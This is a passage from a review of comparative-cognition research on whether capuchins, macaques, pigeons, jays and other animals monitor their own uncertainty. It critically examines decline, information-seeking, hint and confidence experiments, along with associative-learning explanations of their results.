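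A capuchin might give timeouts little weight, since a pellet arrives at once while the food it misses during a timeout never appears. With six options, guessing is worthwhile only if a timeout seems less bad than losing a fifth of a pellet. A monkey that felt each timeout as a loss of between a fifth of a pellet and a whole one would therefore guess with two options and decline with six, which would help to explain why the capuchins declined more with six in 2016. This does not explain the results of Perdue and colleagues' experiments, where a monkey that gave less weight to all delays should still have declined. It would explain them only if the monkeys also felt that a 90-second timeout was little worse than a 30-second wait, and a 30-second wait less than twice as bad as a 6-second one.

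The 2016 result shows that the odds of a lucky guess affect whether capuchins decline a trial, but those odds may not have been the only thing that kept them from declining in 2009, when guessing was already a poor strategy.

The capuchins in the 2014 experiment declined less often than the macaques even with six options, which is also hard to interpret. If they were at chance on the hardest trials, they should have declined more of them, but they may often have had partial knowledge. A monkey that can rule out four of the six stimuli has a 50% chance with the remaining two, and with a 4-second timeout it should answer. Measuring how often each animal was right on the hardest trials when it could not decline would help to separate partial knowledge from reluctance to decline. A six-option display also doesn't rule out response competition. Several similar stimuli may each attract the monkey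 only weakly, which would make it more likely to choose the uncertainty response than it would be with two stimuli.

In a 2014 token task, Zakrzewski and colleagues found that macaques declined more often as the stakes rose. This is the right policy if higher stakes increase the loss from an error but not the reward for the next correct answer. If declining earns nothing and an error loses as much as a correct answer earns, a subject should decline when its chance of being right is below 50%. If an error loses three times as much, that threshold rises to 75%. By contrast, the capuchins in the 2009 study barely reacted when the timeout became more than four times as long. Giving both species the token task would be a fairer comparison, because a capuchin might respond more to losing a token it already has than to a longer wait.

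### Declining a memory test

Hampton (2019) concludes that some primate species may lack metacognition, or may at least find it much harder than others do. His evidence includes memory studies with capuchins, which had mixed results.

Fujita (2009) tested two capuchins on delayed matching to sample with nine alternatives. A guess was right only about 11% of the time, so the monkeys had good reason to avoid tests when they had forgotten the sample. They could escape some tests by touching a key but had to take the others.

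Both monkeys escaped more often after long delays, when they were also less accurate on forced tests. But Subias and colleagues point out that the monkeys still accepted trials they were likely to get wrong. More frequent escapes after long delays are also weak evidence by themselves, in monkeys as in pigeons.

One of the two capuchins was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, and this advantage grew with the delay because its accuracy fell more slowly on chosen tests. Inman and Shettleworth's standard requires this pattern, which Adams and Santi's pigeons did not show. Because the advantage appeared among tests with the same delay, something about the strength of the monkey's memory probably influenced its choices.

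The other capuchin's failure does not show that capuchins generally fail, because each study had only two animals, and a difference between individuals can easily look like a difference between species. One of Hampton's two macaques also performed imperfectly when he varied the delay, although the evidence for both macaques is stronger overall.

Takagi and Fujita (2018) let capuchins choose between two tasks instead of between a test and an escape. According to Subias and colleagues, the monkeys chose the task at which they performed better, but were not significantly more accurate than when they had no choice. A fixed preference could produce this result. If a monkey usually gets 80% of one task right and 70% of the other, and learns to choose the first every time, it will get 80% right, the same as when the experimenter assigns it that task. A monkey that monitored its memory on each trial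 could do better by switching to the second task whenever it had forgotten what it needed for the first. The capuchins' choices show that they had learned which task suited them, but not that they knew what they remembered on a particular trial.

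## Seeking information first and judging an answer afterwards

An animal that likes to gamble may never decline a test, however uncertain it is. Researchers can get around this problem by letting the animal look for the answer before it responds, or by letting it respond and then judging its confidence from a bet it places or from whether it goes to collect its food. Pigeons and capuchins do better on some of these tests than they did with an uncertainty response, but simple explanations could still account for much of their behavior.

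### Pigeons and the hidden sample

In 2009, William Roberts's laboratory at the University of Western Ontario gave pigeons a matching test in which they could choose whether to see the sample. Pecking a triangle lit up a red or green sample for five seconds, and the bird could then earn food by pecking the key of the same colour. Pecking a circle started the test without a sample, and either colour then earned food half the time. When birds saw the sample, they earned food about 90% of the time.

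When both symbols appeared together, the pigeons chose to see the sample on about a fifth of trials at first, and soon almost never. But looking delayed their food by five seconds, so a bird would prefer to skip the sample if food five seconds away was worth less to it than 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the same food now. The researchers therefore added a five-second wait after the circle, and the birds then chose the sample about half the time. When the researchers lengthened the wait to 7.5 seconds, the birds came to prefer the sample strongly, and they still preferred it when the wait returned to five. After the researchers removed the wait, the birds gradually went back to skipping the sample.

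In another of the 2009 experiments, looking at the sample took only one extra peck, or about a second, and the sample stayed on while the bird chose. The pigeons were right about 80% of the time after looking, yet they looked on only half the trials and did not look more often over twenty sessions. Skipping the peck to get food sooner would make sense only if food lost more than a third of its value in that second, which seems unlikely even for pigeons.

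In *Pigeons prefer conditional stimuli over their absence*, Zentall and Stagner (2010) let pigeons choose between two options that showed a sample for the same length of time. One option gave a red or green sample that showed which colour to peck, and the other gave a yellow or blue sample that was unrelated to the answer. The pigeons generally preferred the useful sample, and most of them switched when the researchers swapped the two options. Zentall and Stagner do not call this metacognition. The useful sample also brought more food, and according to Roberts and colleagues, Zentall and Stagner later found no preference when both kinds of sample brought the same amount.

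That later result is less damaging than it looks, because a hungry pigeon has no use for information that brings no extra food. A bigger weakness is that the birds in these experiments never knew the answer beforehand, so the best policy was the same on every trial and a bird could learn it from the food alone. To show uncertainty monitoring, a bird would have to look more often when it did not know the answer than when it did. One of the 2009 experiments came closer to testing this by letting the birds see a sample again. They seemed unwilling to look, but here too the reminder delayed their food.

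Roberts and colleagues later found that pigeons would look for information before choosing if guessing took more effort. Five birds could peck a side key at once and earn food half the time, or look first by pecking a centre key, which turned red or green to show which side was correct. The researchers initially rewarded the centre peck with food too, and when they stopped, the birds looked on only about 21% of trials. The researchers then gradually raised the number of pecks required on the side key from one to twenty, and three of the birds began to look consistently. The other two did so once looking no longer delayed the food. By the end, the five birds looked on 88% of trials, compared with 31% for control birds whose centre key gave no useful information.

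The number of pecks required helps explain the change. When a side key needed one peck, a guessing bird made two pecks per reward on average, and a bird that looked first made about the same number. When the key needed twenty, guessing took forty pecks per reward and looking first took only about twenty-one. Roberts and colleagues suggest that pigeons may just be drawn to signs that predict food, much as they will peck a light that regularly comes on before grain, which would not require any sense of lacking knowledge.

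### Hints for unfamiliar sequences

Hint experiments vary what the animal knows. In a 2007 study by Kornell, Son and Terrace, macaques learned lists of four photographs, which they had to touch in a fixed order. The photographs in a list stayed the same on every trial, but their positions changed. A monkey could ask for a hint, which highlighted the next photograph, but it then earned an ordinary pellet instead of a sweet. The macaques asked for hints more often on new lists than on familiar ones, and less often as their accuracy rose.

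Iwasaki and colleagues adapted this task for pigeons in 2013, using three pictures. A hint put a frame around the next correct picture. Sequences completed without hints always earned food, while those completed with hints earned it 50–100% of the time, depending on the stage of the experiment. Two of the four pigeons asked for more hints early in learning a new sequence than at the end. They also asked for more when their performance was poor on trials that offered no hints. But the hint symbol appeared alongside the pictures, so response competition could explain this result.

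In the 2018 experiment, pigeons had to choose whether to receive hints before they saw the pictures. A start symbol at the beginning of each trial showed whether the coming list was familiar or new, and the bird then chose a trial with hints or one without. Correct sequences with hints earned food 60% or 75% of the time. Two of the four pigeons chose hints significantly more often before new lists than before the familiar one, and one of them did so clearly from the earliest test sessions.

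Asking for hints could improve a pigeon's chance of earning food. A pigeon that pecks three pictures in a random order, without repeating any, gets the sequence right one time in six, while one that follows the hints correctly earns food at least 60% of the time.

Because the pigeons chose early, response competition can't explain their choices. Neither can the length of a memory delay, since the task had none. But the pigeons could have used the start symbol. In training, one symbol had come before a list they knew well and the other before lists on which they made many errors. A bird might treat the second symbol as a sign that it would do poorly and choose the option that had helped it before, without checking what it remembered.

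Iwasaki and colleagues point out that the birds never saw the start symbols together with the hint choice during training, so they could not have learned directly to choose hints when they saw one of the symbols. This is a good argument in the case of the bird that chose selectively from the start. But the symbol is still a public cue in Hampton's sense, because an observer who knew the bird's record could also have used it to predict when the bird would need help. The evidence would be better if a bird, on lists with the same start symbol, did better after refusing hints than when hints were unavailable.

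### Capuchins uncover a sample

Capuchins did much better than pigeons on a version of the Roberts test. Beran and Smith (2011), in *Information seeking by rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, showed monkeys the possible answers but covered the sample. A monkey could guess at once or move a cursor to a symbol that removed the cover. All eight macaques and all seven capuchins learned to uncover the sample, often in their first session. This speed makes it unlikely that they were gradually learning which response brought more food.

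When the task became more varied, four of the eight macaques handled all four types of trial that Beran and Smith gave them, but none of the seven capuchins did. A monkey can pass the basic test by uncovering the sample every time, but it has to adjust when the trials differ in what information is missing.

Half of the macaques also failed, so success did not divide entirely by species. If species made no difference and exactly four of the fifteen monkeys succeeded, all four would be macaques about 5% of the time. The result suggests a difference between the species, but the sample is too small to establish one without support from other tasks.

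### Tubes and cups

Most other studies of information seeking in capuchins use hidden food. In a task that Call and Carpenter introduced with apes and children in 2001, the experimenter puts food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The subject can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. A subject that knows when it is ignorant should look mainly when it did not see where the food went. Looking for food comes naturally to animals and needs little training, which Marsh (2019) regards as a major advantage over the uncertainty response.

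Macaques do well on this task. In 2004, Hampton and others tested nine with four tubes, and all nine looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. On those trials, they chose correctly 84% of the time when they looked first, but only 22% of the time, about chance, on the few trials when they did not. Macaques can also do this without training. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, Rosati and Santos (2016) gave 120 macaques a single decision each. Monkeys that had watched the experimenter hide the food tended to go straight to the right place, while those whose view had been blocked tended to peer into a spot from which they could check both hiding places.

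Capuchins also look for food before choosing, but often when they don't need to. Paukner, Anderson and Fujita (2006), in *Redundant food searches by capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, gave five of them three tubes, some opaque and some transparent. Three monkeys found the food on nearly every trial, but they looked down the transparent tubes as often as the opaque ones, even though the food was visible through the sides. The monkeys also looked into bent tubes, which could not show them anything useful. Paukner and her co-workers suggested that the monkeys may not have understood that the food they saw from above was the same food they saw through the end of the tube. If so, we can infer little from their looking about their knowledge of their own minds.

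Basile, Hampton, Suomi and Murray gave capuchins the macaques' four-tube task in 2009. In the first experiment, one monkey looked significantly more after hidden baiting. Three did in the second, where the researchers took more care to ensure that the monkeys watched the baiting, and none did in the third, where looking took more effort. Later accounts differ because they use results from different experiments. Subias and colleagues count three of the five monkeys as selective, based on the second experiment, while Jordan and others, in a 2025 paper, count only one, based on the first.

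The third experiment is the most informative. Looking into a tube takes a monkey little effort, and even one that watched the baiting may be unsure of its memory. Suppose it remembers the right tube 90% of the time. Looking raises its chance of food to nearly 100%, so it should look whenever avoiding the effort is worth less than a tenth of the reward. If it has not seen the baiting, its chance without looking is only 25%, and it should look even if avoiding the effort is worth more than half the reward. If looking becomes harder, the monkey should therefore stop looking when it has seen the baiting but continue when it has not. Subias and colleagues report this pattern in apes and macaques, whereas capuchins looked less whether or not they had seen the baiting.

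Unnecessary looks alone do not distinguish the species. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* describes monkeys that sometimes checked for food when they already remembered where it was. Only one of them adjusted its looking to both the effort involved and the value of the food.

Vining and Marsh (2015) used a simpler arrangement, with two cups on a transparent shelf and very little training. All three capuchins tended to look up through the shelf more often when the baiting had been hidden from them, and the difference was significant for two of them. They did not look less when they could have inferred where the food was. Macaques have not clearly shown this pattern either, and apes show it only sometimes, so the failure is not specific to capuchins.

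### Detecting a gap and knowing what is missing

An animal might detect a gap in its knowledge without knowing what is missing. A person who leaves the house feeling that she has forgotten something may pat all her pockets, but if she realises that she has forgotten her keys, she goes to the hook by the door. The tube task cannot distinguish these cases because it offers only one way to look. In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) gave capuchins two ways to look.

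In the first experiment, nine monkeys chose among three cups, each with an upper and a lower compartment. One cup held food in the top, one in the bottom, and one in both, which made it the best choice. A monkey could stand up to see into the tops or crouch to look up through a transparent stand into the bottoms. The experimenter filled some compartments in full view and others behind a screen, then gave the monkey five seconds to peek before it chose. A monkey that had watched her fill only the bottoms needed to look from above, and one that had watched her fill only the tops needed to look from below.

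The capuchins peeked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, but they did not adjust how they peeked to the information they were missing. The one apparent exception was that they looked from above at a different rate when they had not seen any of the food being placed. However, many of them had started peeking as soon as the screen was removed, before the experimenter had finished placing the food. In a second experiment, she kept the cups too far away for the monkeys to see inside until all the food was in place, and this difference disappeared.

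The third experiment tested whether capuchins would look for something other than food. Sixteen monkeys chose among four cups and were rewarded only for picking an open one with food in it. On some trials every cup was open but only one held food, so the monkey needed to look from below. On others every cup held food but three had lids, so it needed to look from above. On the rest the cups differed in both ways, and it needed both views. The monkeys saw the cups at the start of each trial, before the experimenter rearranged them out of sight, so they could have known what they needed to find out.

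The capuchins peeked more when small screens hid the cups. They seemed to look from above more often than from below, although from above they could see only the lids. This counts against the idea that capuchins simply search until they see food. But again, where they looked did not depend on what information was missing.

Jordan and colleagues also checked whether an appropriate peek, one that could supply the missing information, led to better choices.

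| Experiment | Correct by chance | Correct with everything visible | Correct after an appropriate peek | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: food in two compartments | 33% | 61% | 58% | 48% |
| Second: cups kept at a distance | 33% | Not tested | 52% | 46% |
| Third: food and lids | 25% | 68% | 38% | 34% |

None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant, but they do not all mean the same thing. In the first experiment, the monkeys chose correctly only 61% of the time even with transparent cups. An appropriate peek could hardly have raised their accuracy much above that, and 58% is close to that limit. With nine monkeys and one session of opaque cups, the experiment could not distinguish a ten-point benefit from none.

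The small gain in the third experiment is harder to explain away, because the monkeys had room to improve from 34% to about 68% but gained only four points. A benefit of more than about 18 points looks unlikely given the published standard errors. So the capuchins either learned little from peeking or made little use of what they learned.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect a gap in their knowledge, perhaps through a feeling of uncertainty, but probably do not know what would fill it. They connect this to Hampton's idea that a monkey's metamemory may work like a flag, which signals that a memory is present or strong without giving its details. A capuchin with such a flag could sensibly skip a memory test when it had forgotten the sample, but could not use the flag to work out where to look.

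The second half of this conclusion depends on more than self-knowledge. To choose the right peek, a monkey also had to remember which kind of trial it was in and work out which view would help. A capuchin might know that it had not seen the tops of the cups and still fail to realise that standing up would show them. The monkey also had to wait five seconds before choosing whether or not it peeked, so it had little reason to avoid a useless look.

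The first half has a problem too, because the monkeys peeked more when they could not see into the cups, which is not quite the same as not knowing what was inside. If their peeking depended on what they knew, they should have peeked less on the opaque-cup trials where they had watched the experimenter place every piece of food. In the second experiment, which measured this most cleanly, no type of peek varied significantly with how much of the baiting they had seen. They might have forgotten where some of the four pieces were, or they might have a habit of inspecting anything they cannot see into. The capuchins that looked more after hidden baiting in the tube and cup studies are better evidence that the species can detect a gap in its knowledge, since those tubes and cups were equally opaque whether the baiting was hidden or visible.

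This study did not test macaques with the same cups, so it does not show that they would have matched their peeks any better. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which macaques uncovered more or less of a picture depending on how much more information they needed to classify it. This shows that they respond to how much information is missing, which a simple flag for "unknown" would not allow, but they could do this without knowing which part is missing.

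### Confidence after the answer

In a 2011 study by Nakamura and others, six pigeons and three bantams (small chickens) searched a screen for the one disk of a different colour. After pecking a disk, the bird chose between two symbols. "Risk" brought food if the bird had pecked the right disk and a timeout if it had not. "Safe" brought food about a third of the time, whichever disk the bird had pecked. If we disregard the timeout, a bird should choose "safe" when its chance of being right is below about a third.

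Eight of the nine birds chose "safe" more often after errors than after correct answers. Some continued to do so with new displays, and one pigeon did so in a different task, classifying lines. This makes it unlikely that these birds had only learned which disks to distrust. They could still have chosen "safe" whenever they had been slow to peck. One could test this by comparing right and wrong answers that took equally long. If the birds still chose "safe" more often after the wrong ones, their speed could not be the reason.

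Even a bird that relied on its speed would be monitoring uncertainty, though from a public cue.

The birds in Nakamura's experiment judged their answers about something they could see. When Sutton and Shettleworth asked pigeons to judge their memory after a matching test, a few birds occasionally showed a suggestive pattern, but Roberts and colleagues report no convincing evidence overall that the birds could do this. Pigeons may therefore find it easier to judge an answer about something they can see than about something they have to remember.

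Macaques have transferred the skill of judging their own answers from a perceptual task to a memory task. Kornell, Son and Terrace first trained them to bet tokens on whether they had picked the largest or smallest of nine circles. The monkeys then took a memory test for pictures, and from the beginning they bet high more often after correct answers than after errors. In Nakamura's study, only one pigeon transferred its betting to a new task, and both of its tasks were visual judgments.

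Researchers have tested capuchins with a task in which the animal shows its confidence by moving. *Go when you know* (2015) describes a version for chimpanzees. The animal answered a memory test on a computer, and a correct answer earned food at a dispenser some distance away, but the chimpanzee lost the food if it didn't get there in time. The chimpanzees set off before they learned whether they were right, and did so more often after correct answers, although nobody had trained them to.

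Smith, Parrish and colleagues (2020) adapted the test for capuchins in *Capuchin monkeys (sometimes) go when they know*, with the computer and the dispenser in different places. According to Subias and colleagues, the monkeys' movements and response times suggested that they could monitor their confidence, but they moved less precisely and flexibly than the chimpanzees had.

This test suits capuchins better than the uncertainty response because the monkey does not have to learn what an abstract symbol means or give up a chance of food. It only has to move towards food when it expects some. The rewards still affect how often it should go. If the effort of the trip offsets a fifth of a pellet's value, a monkey should set off whenever its chance of being right is above 20%, which will include many times when its answer was wrong. A less precise pattern of movement could therefore mean that capuchins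 have a weaker sense of their own accuracy than chimpanzees, or that they mind a wasted trip less.

Like the birds, a capuchin could decide whether to go based on how quickly it had answered, or on what it had learned about which pictures tend to bring food.

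## What the failures suggest about cognitive prerequisites

A capuchin that answers every hard trial may lack an ability that macaques have, or it may sense its uncertainty and guess anyway. Some researchers doubt that even macaques monitor their own minds, and think they have only learned which choices are rewarded. These explanations predict different patterns of success and failure, so testing a range of species can partly distinguish them.

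### Working memory and attention

Working memory holds information for a few seconds while an animal uses it, and executive attention keeps the animal on its task despite distractions. If uncertainty monitoring depends on these resources, an animal that runs short of them should stop declining hard trials but still be able to classify displays.

Smith, Coutinho and colleagues (2013), in *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, tested this with four macaques on the sparse-dense task. The third response was an uncertainty response in some conditions and a middle response in others. The researchers sometimes added a memory task, so the monkey had to hold something in mind while it classified the box of pixels.

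*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, a later article by Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), explains the reasoning behind the experiment. The researchers expected the "sparse" and "dense" responses to be well-learned habits that needed little working memory, and declining to be a deliberate decision that needed much more. The experiment used 60 densities, each with 1.8% more lit pixels than the one below. The lower 30 counted as sparse and the upper 30 as dense, so trials around levels 30 and 31 were the hardest.

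The memory task disrupted the uncertainty responses far more than the sparse, middle or dense ones. The middle response serves as a control because the monkeys used it for much the same displays as the uncertainty response, so the memory task did not just disrupt any third response or any response to an intermediate density.

Under this load, the macaques behaved rather like the capuchins in the 2009 study, which learned the middle response easily but hardly ever declined. Perhaps capuchins have only about as much attention to spare as macaques do when distracted. The density task is unlikely to have used up the capuchins' capacity, though, because the box stays in view and the task requires little memory. Capuchins would have to have less capacity than macaques to begin with, or need more of it to decline. Researchers could test this by measuring each capuchin's working memory separately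 and checking whether those with more of it decline more selectively.

The macaques' result has other possible explanations. The uncertainty response earned no food, so it may have been the monkeys' weakest habit and the first they dropped when distracted. The memory task may also have made declining less worthwhile by lengthening each trial. If a trial lasts 3 seconds, a monkey misses almost seven trials during a 20-second timeout. If the memory task stretches the trial to 10 seconds, it misses only two. Even if the monkey can earn food on both tasks, it loses four chances of food instead of seven. A comparison with trials that had an equally long pause but nothing to remember would show whether trial length matters.

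Brain studies give the explanation some independent support. In 2015, Paul and others scanned people doing a similar density task. Correct sparse and dense answers were associated with activity in visual areas and parts of the brain involved in learned habits, while uncertainty responses were associated with activity in a wide network that included the prefrontal cortex. Some of this difference may reflect trial difficulty, because people mostly decline hard trials and get easy ones right.

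The evidence from monkeys avoids this problem. Subias and colleagues describe several studies of macaques with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region closely tied to working memory. The impairment affected the monkeys' judgments of their own performance separately from the memory or perception they were judging. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement*, four macaques showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a reward, and all four could tell their right answers from their wrong ones on both a memory task and a perceptual task.

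Iwasaki and colleagues use the same idea to explain why pigeons do poorly on delayed matching to sample. The sample changes on every trial, so a bird has to remember the current one without confusing it with earlier ones. They suspect this leaves too little working memory for the bird to monitor what it remembers. They cite the 2013 macaque experiment and studies in which overloading people's working memory made them judge their own performance less accurately. They describe the macaques' main task as delayed matching, but it was the density task, and a second task loaded their working memory. The experiment therefore does not show that the effort of remembering something can prevent an animal from judging that memory.

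If Iwasaki and colleagues are right, pigeons should do better when they have less to remember. Two of their four birds asked for more hints on unfamiliar lists, a task that depends on long-term memory. But Sole and colleagues' pigeons only had to look at a display, and they were still no more accurate when they could decline. Memory load also does not explain why Inman and Shettleworth's birds used the escape option more effectively once the test images appeared, since they had to remember the same sample either way. A more direct test would copy the macaque experiment, with pigeons classifying displays while they remember the position of a light. If monitoring needs working memory, their escapes should become less selective even if they classify as well as before.

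### Old World and New World primates

Macaques and apes are Old World primates, whose ancestors separated from those of capuchins and other New World monkeys roughly 40 million years ago. If uncertainty monitoring arose or became stronger in the Old World branch after that split, macaques and apes should generally pass these tests, and New World monkeys should fail them or pass less convincingly.

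The results so far fit this prediction. Subias and colleagues find a consensus that great apes and some macaque species can monitor some of their cognitive processes, but the evidence on capuchins is unclear. Smith and colleagues believe such comparisons are beginning to show where in evolution the ability emerged.

But the comparison involves very few species, and most of the New World evidence comes from capuchins. Macaques and capuchins differ in many ways, and any of these differences will look like a difference between the two branches if nobody tests other species. Suppose half of all monkey species could monitor uncertainty, regardless of ancestry. If we picked one species at random from each branch, there would be a one-in-four chance that the Old World species would succeed and the New World species would fail.

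Lemurs could help date the origin of uncertainty monitoring because their line separated from the monkey and ape line before Old World and New World monkeys split. If lemurs monitored uncertainty well, the ability would probably be older than that split, and capuchins would have lost some of it or failed to show it in the tests. If lemurs failed, that would fit a later origin but would not show whether the ability arose before or after capuchins branched off.

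Some non-primates also appear to monitor uncertainty. In 1995, Smith and others tested a dolphin named Natua, who made one response to a tone of 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone. He could also decline a trial and get an easy one next. He declined most often at around 2,085 hertz, less than 1% below the high tone and close to the smallest difference he could hear. Foote and Crystal found that rats declined difficult duration judgments, and in 2017 Templer, Lee and Preston reported that rats could transfer metacognitive responses between memory tests based on odours.

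The results for crows and jays are harder to interpret. In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) note that Goto and Watanabe's crows seemed able to judge a memory test after answering, but not before. In their own experiment, they hid a jay's favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffled the cups once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones. A blue cup always held the bird's second-favourite food. The jay could lift only one cup, so lifting the blue one meant declining the test.

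| Jay | Declined easy trials | Declined hard trials | Correct on the hard tests it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolcinea | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Loconsole and colleagues count Dolcinea, Jaylo and Poe as successful because they declined significantly more than half of the hard trials. This is an odd standard, since what matters is whether a bird declines more often when it is less likely to be right. Jaylo declined 37 percentage points more often on hard trials than on easy ones, and Chinook 36 points more often, but Chinook was not counted as successful.

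A jay could also have learned to choose the blue cup after a long shuffle. Loconsole and colleagues reply that a bird using such a rule would have been at chance on the hard tests it took, whereas the three successful birds were right at least 80% of the time. But a jay that can follow a long shuffle 80% of the time, and declines some of these trials at random, would still get about 80% of the others right without any sense of which ones it has lost track of. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed hard trials that the birds could not decline. The successful birds also took only about a dozen hard tests each. Response competition could have played a part too, because the blue cup was presented alongside the red ones.

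Success in rats, jays or dolphins does not by itself refute an Old World origin, because similar abilities can evolve more than once. If rats and macaques monitor uncertainty and capuchins do not, the ability may have arisen separately in the lines leading to rats and macaques. It may equally have arisen once, in a common ancestor, and later weakened in capuchins. Researchers need to test more species from each branch to decide between these histories.

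### Pooled results from birds, rats and bees

A 2023 meta-analysis, *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, combined 11 papers in which pigeons, rats, large-billed crows or bees could decline a test. It left out the dolphin experiment, which had a single subject. For each animal, the researchers calculated the chosen-forced advantage and an opt-out difference (the percentage of trials it declined at the hardest level minus the percentage at the easiest). They averaged the two into a composite score.

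| Measure | Pooled result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-forced advantage | 0.060 | 0.028 to 0.092 |
| Opt-out difference | 0.297 | 0.154 to 0.440 |
| Composite score | 0.173 | 0.112 to 0.233 |

On average, the animals were six percentage points more accurate on tests they chose to take, and declined the hardest tests about 30 points more often than the easiest. The researchers conclude that these species can monitor uncertainty. Every study except Inman and Shettleworth's had a composite score reliably above zero. But about five-sixths of the pooled composite comes from the difference in how often the animals declined hard and easy tests. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy difference, because learning about delays or displays can produce it.

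The studies' results also varied widely. On all three measures, more than 90% of the variation between studies seemed to come from real differences rather than chance. The researchers tested whether species, task type (memory or perceptual), or the timing of the judgment (before or after the test) explained this variation. Task type was related to the chosen-forced advantage, and timing to the opt-out difference, but neither was significantly related to the composite score. Species had no significant effect on any measure.

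With only 11 papers, this is weak evidence that the species are alike. The confidence interval for the chosen-forced advantage implies that results varied between studies with a standard deviation of roughly five percentage points. If two species had three studies each, their averages would have to differ by almost nine points, more than the whole pooled advantage, to reach statistical significance. If the true difference were six points, such a comparison would detect it only about one time in four.

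Some theories hold that metacognition needs a well-developed prefrontal cortex, which birds and bees lack. A weaker version is that it needs a large brain. The researchers found no significant correlation between any of the three measures and brain weight, the number of neurons, or the ratio of brain to body weight. They suggest that other features may matter more, such as how densely neurons are packed or whether species share certain simple circuits. They also point out that large parts of a bird's forebrain function similarly to the mammalian cortex.

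The lack of a correlation means little because there were only four species. Testing more pigeons would not help much, since each would be paired with the same brain weight. If each species counts as one data point, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The meta-analysis also included no primates, so it cannot show whether macaques are better at monitoring uncertainty than rats or birds, or why they differ from capuchins.

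### Tolerance for risk

Capuchins may notice that they are uncertain but mind the risk less than macaques do. Iwasaki and colleagues cite this as an example of how an unsuitable test can hide an ability. The explanation fits the experiments in which capuchins declined more often when a guess was less likely to succeed, and it could partly explain why macaques still declined more often than capuchins in *What are my chances?*.

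Tolerance for risk affects how many trials an animal declines, but it does not explain why capuchins sometimes decline the wrong ones. Suppose two monkeys each have a 50% chance of success on some trials, 70% on others and 90% on the rest. A cautious monkey might decline whenever its chance is below 80%, and a bolder one only when it is below 60%. The bolder monkey declines fewer trials, but they are still the hardest ones. Some of the capuchins in Perdue and colleagues' experiments declined trials with no clear relation to difficulty, which suggests a poor signal of uncertainty or a failure to connect the signal with the response.

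Risk tolerance also doesn't fit the way capuchins look for hidden food. A risk-tolerant animal should skip some useful looks to save effort, but capuchins often look when they don't need to, even into transparent tubes.

Hesitation might show whether capuchins sense uncertainty without acting on it. Natua, the dolphin, sometimes swam slowly towards the responses, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know which tones he had heard rated this behaviour highest at about the pitches where he most often declined. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult* proposes comparing such signs in risk-tolerant and risk-averse species, including capuchins and macaques. It distinguishes an animal's tendency to waver from its ability to use that wavering, and from how easily it learns to do so.

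If capuchins waver on hard density trials as much as macaques do but still answer, they probably register the difficulty and either accept the risk or have not learned to use that information. A larger penalty for errors could help distinguish the two. If they do not waver, they are less likely to be sensing uncertainty and tolerating it. Wavering would not prove metacognition, though, since an animal can also hesitate when it is equally drawn to two responses.

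### Learning and the appraisal of risk

Even the successful animals may be responding to the likely results of their actions rather than to their own state of mind. In 2012, the psychologist Mike Le Pelley argued that simple reinforcement learning can explain their uncertainty responses. In these models, the animal associates each impression of a display or tone with each possible response, and strengthens or weakens those associations according to the outcome of every trial.

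A simple version of the rule is

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*outcome* − *V*),

where *V* is the stored value of a response and *α* is a small number that sets how fast the animal learns. Over many trials, *V* settles near the response's average payoff. The animal will therefore come to decline whenever answering pays less on average, as the break-even formula recommends, without ever estimating its chance of being right.

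Smith, Beran and others think the capuchins' failures count against associative models, because animals so good at learning associations should also have learned to decline trials. Smith and colleagues extend the argument to other species. They argue that the pattern of successes and failures would be different if all of these species could produce uncertainty responses by association.

Defenders of the models can answer that species may learn by the same rule but weigh outcomes differently. An animal that gives timeouts little weight would learn to guess. Subias and colleagues report a similar reply from researchers who think only humans have metacognition, that species may differ in their cognitive styles or that the methods may suit some species better than others. The explanation based on weighting works well for the 2009 experiments but less well for Perdue and colleagues' version, where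 the capuchins were only trading one delay against another. A defender would need another difference, such as slower learning from small differences in delay, and would have to show it in a separate task to avoid adjusting the model to fit each result.

Macaques can also decline trials in conditions that make simple avoidance harder. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking*, Smith, Redford and colleagues mixed four tasks at random from trial to trial. Four of the five macaques still declined adaptively, which suggests that they used a signal common to all four tasks. A learning model could store separate values for each task, but we would then have to explain how the monkeys learned them all.

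Smith and colleagues object more generally in their 2019 article that an animal cannot learn to avoid a tone at the limit of hearing as a stimulus, because it sometimes sounds high and sometimes low. Natua could hardly have recognised 2,085 hertz as a separate kind of tone. They predict that nobody will ever condition a reflex, such as a blink, to the feeling of uncertainty at a threshold. But a learning model requires only a range of impressions for which both answers have often been wrong, not a separate kind of tone. Sole and colleagues' account of the pigeons relies on such a range.

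They also object that the models are psychologically empty, because the same equations could fit the choices of a person who was plainly aware of being uncertain. They are right that a good fit does not prove that an animal lacks metacognition, but the choices alone cannot prove that the animal has it either.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a different first-order explanation, meaning one in which the animal does not represent its own mental states. According to Subias and colleagues, he and Williams propose that animals estimate how risky an action is, or react to a feeling such as anxiety, without being aware that they lack knowledge. A macaque might feel uneasy about answering "dense" and choose the uncertainty response because it feels safer.

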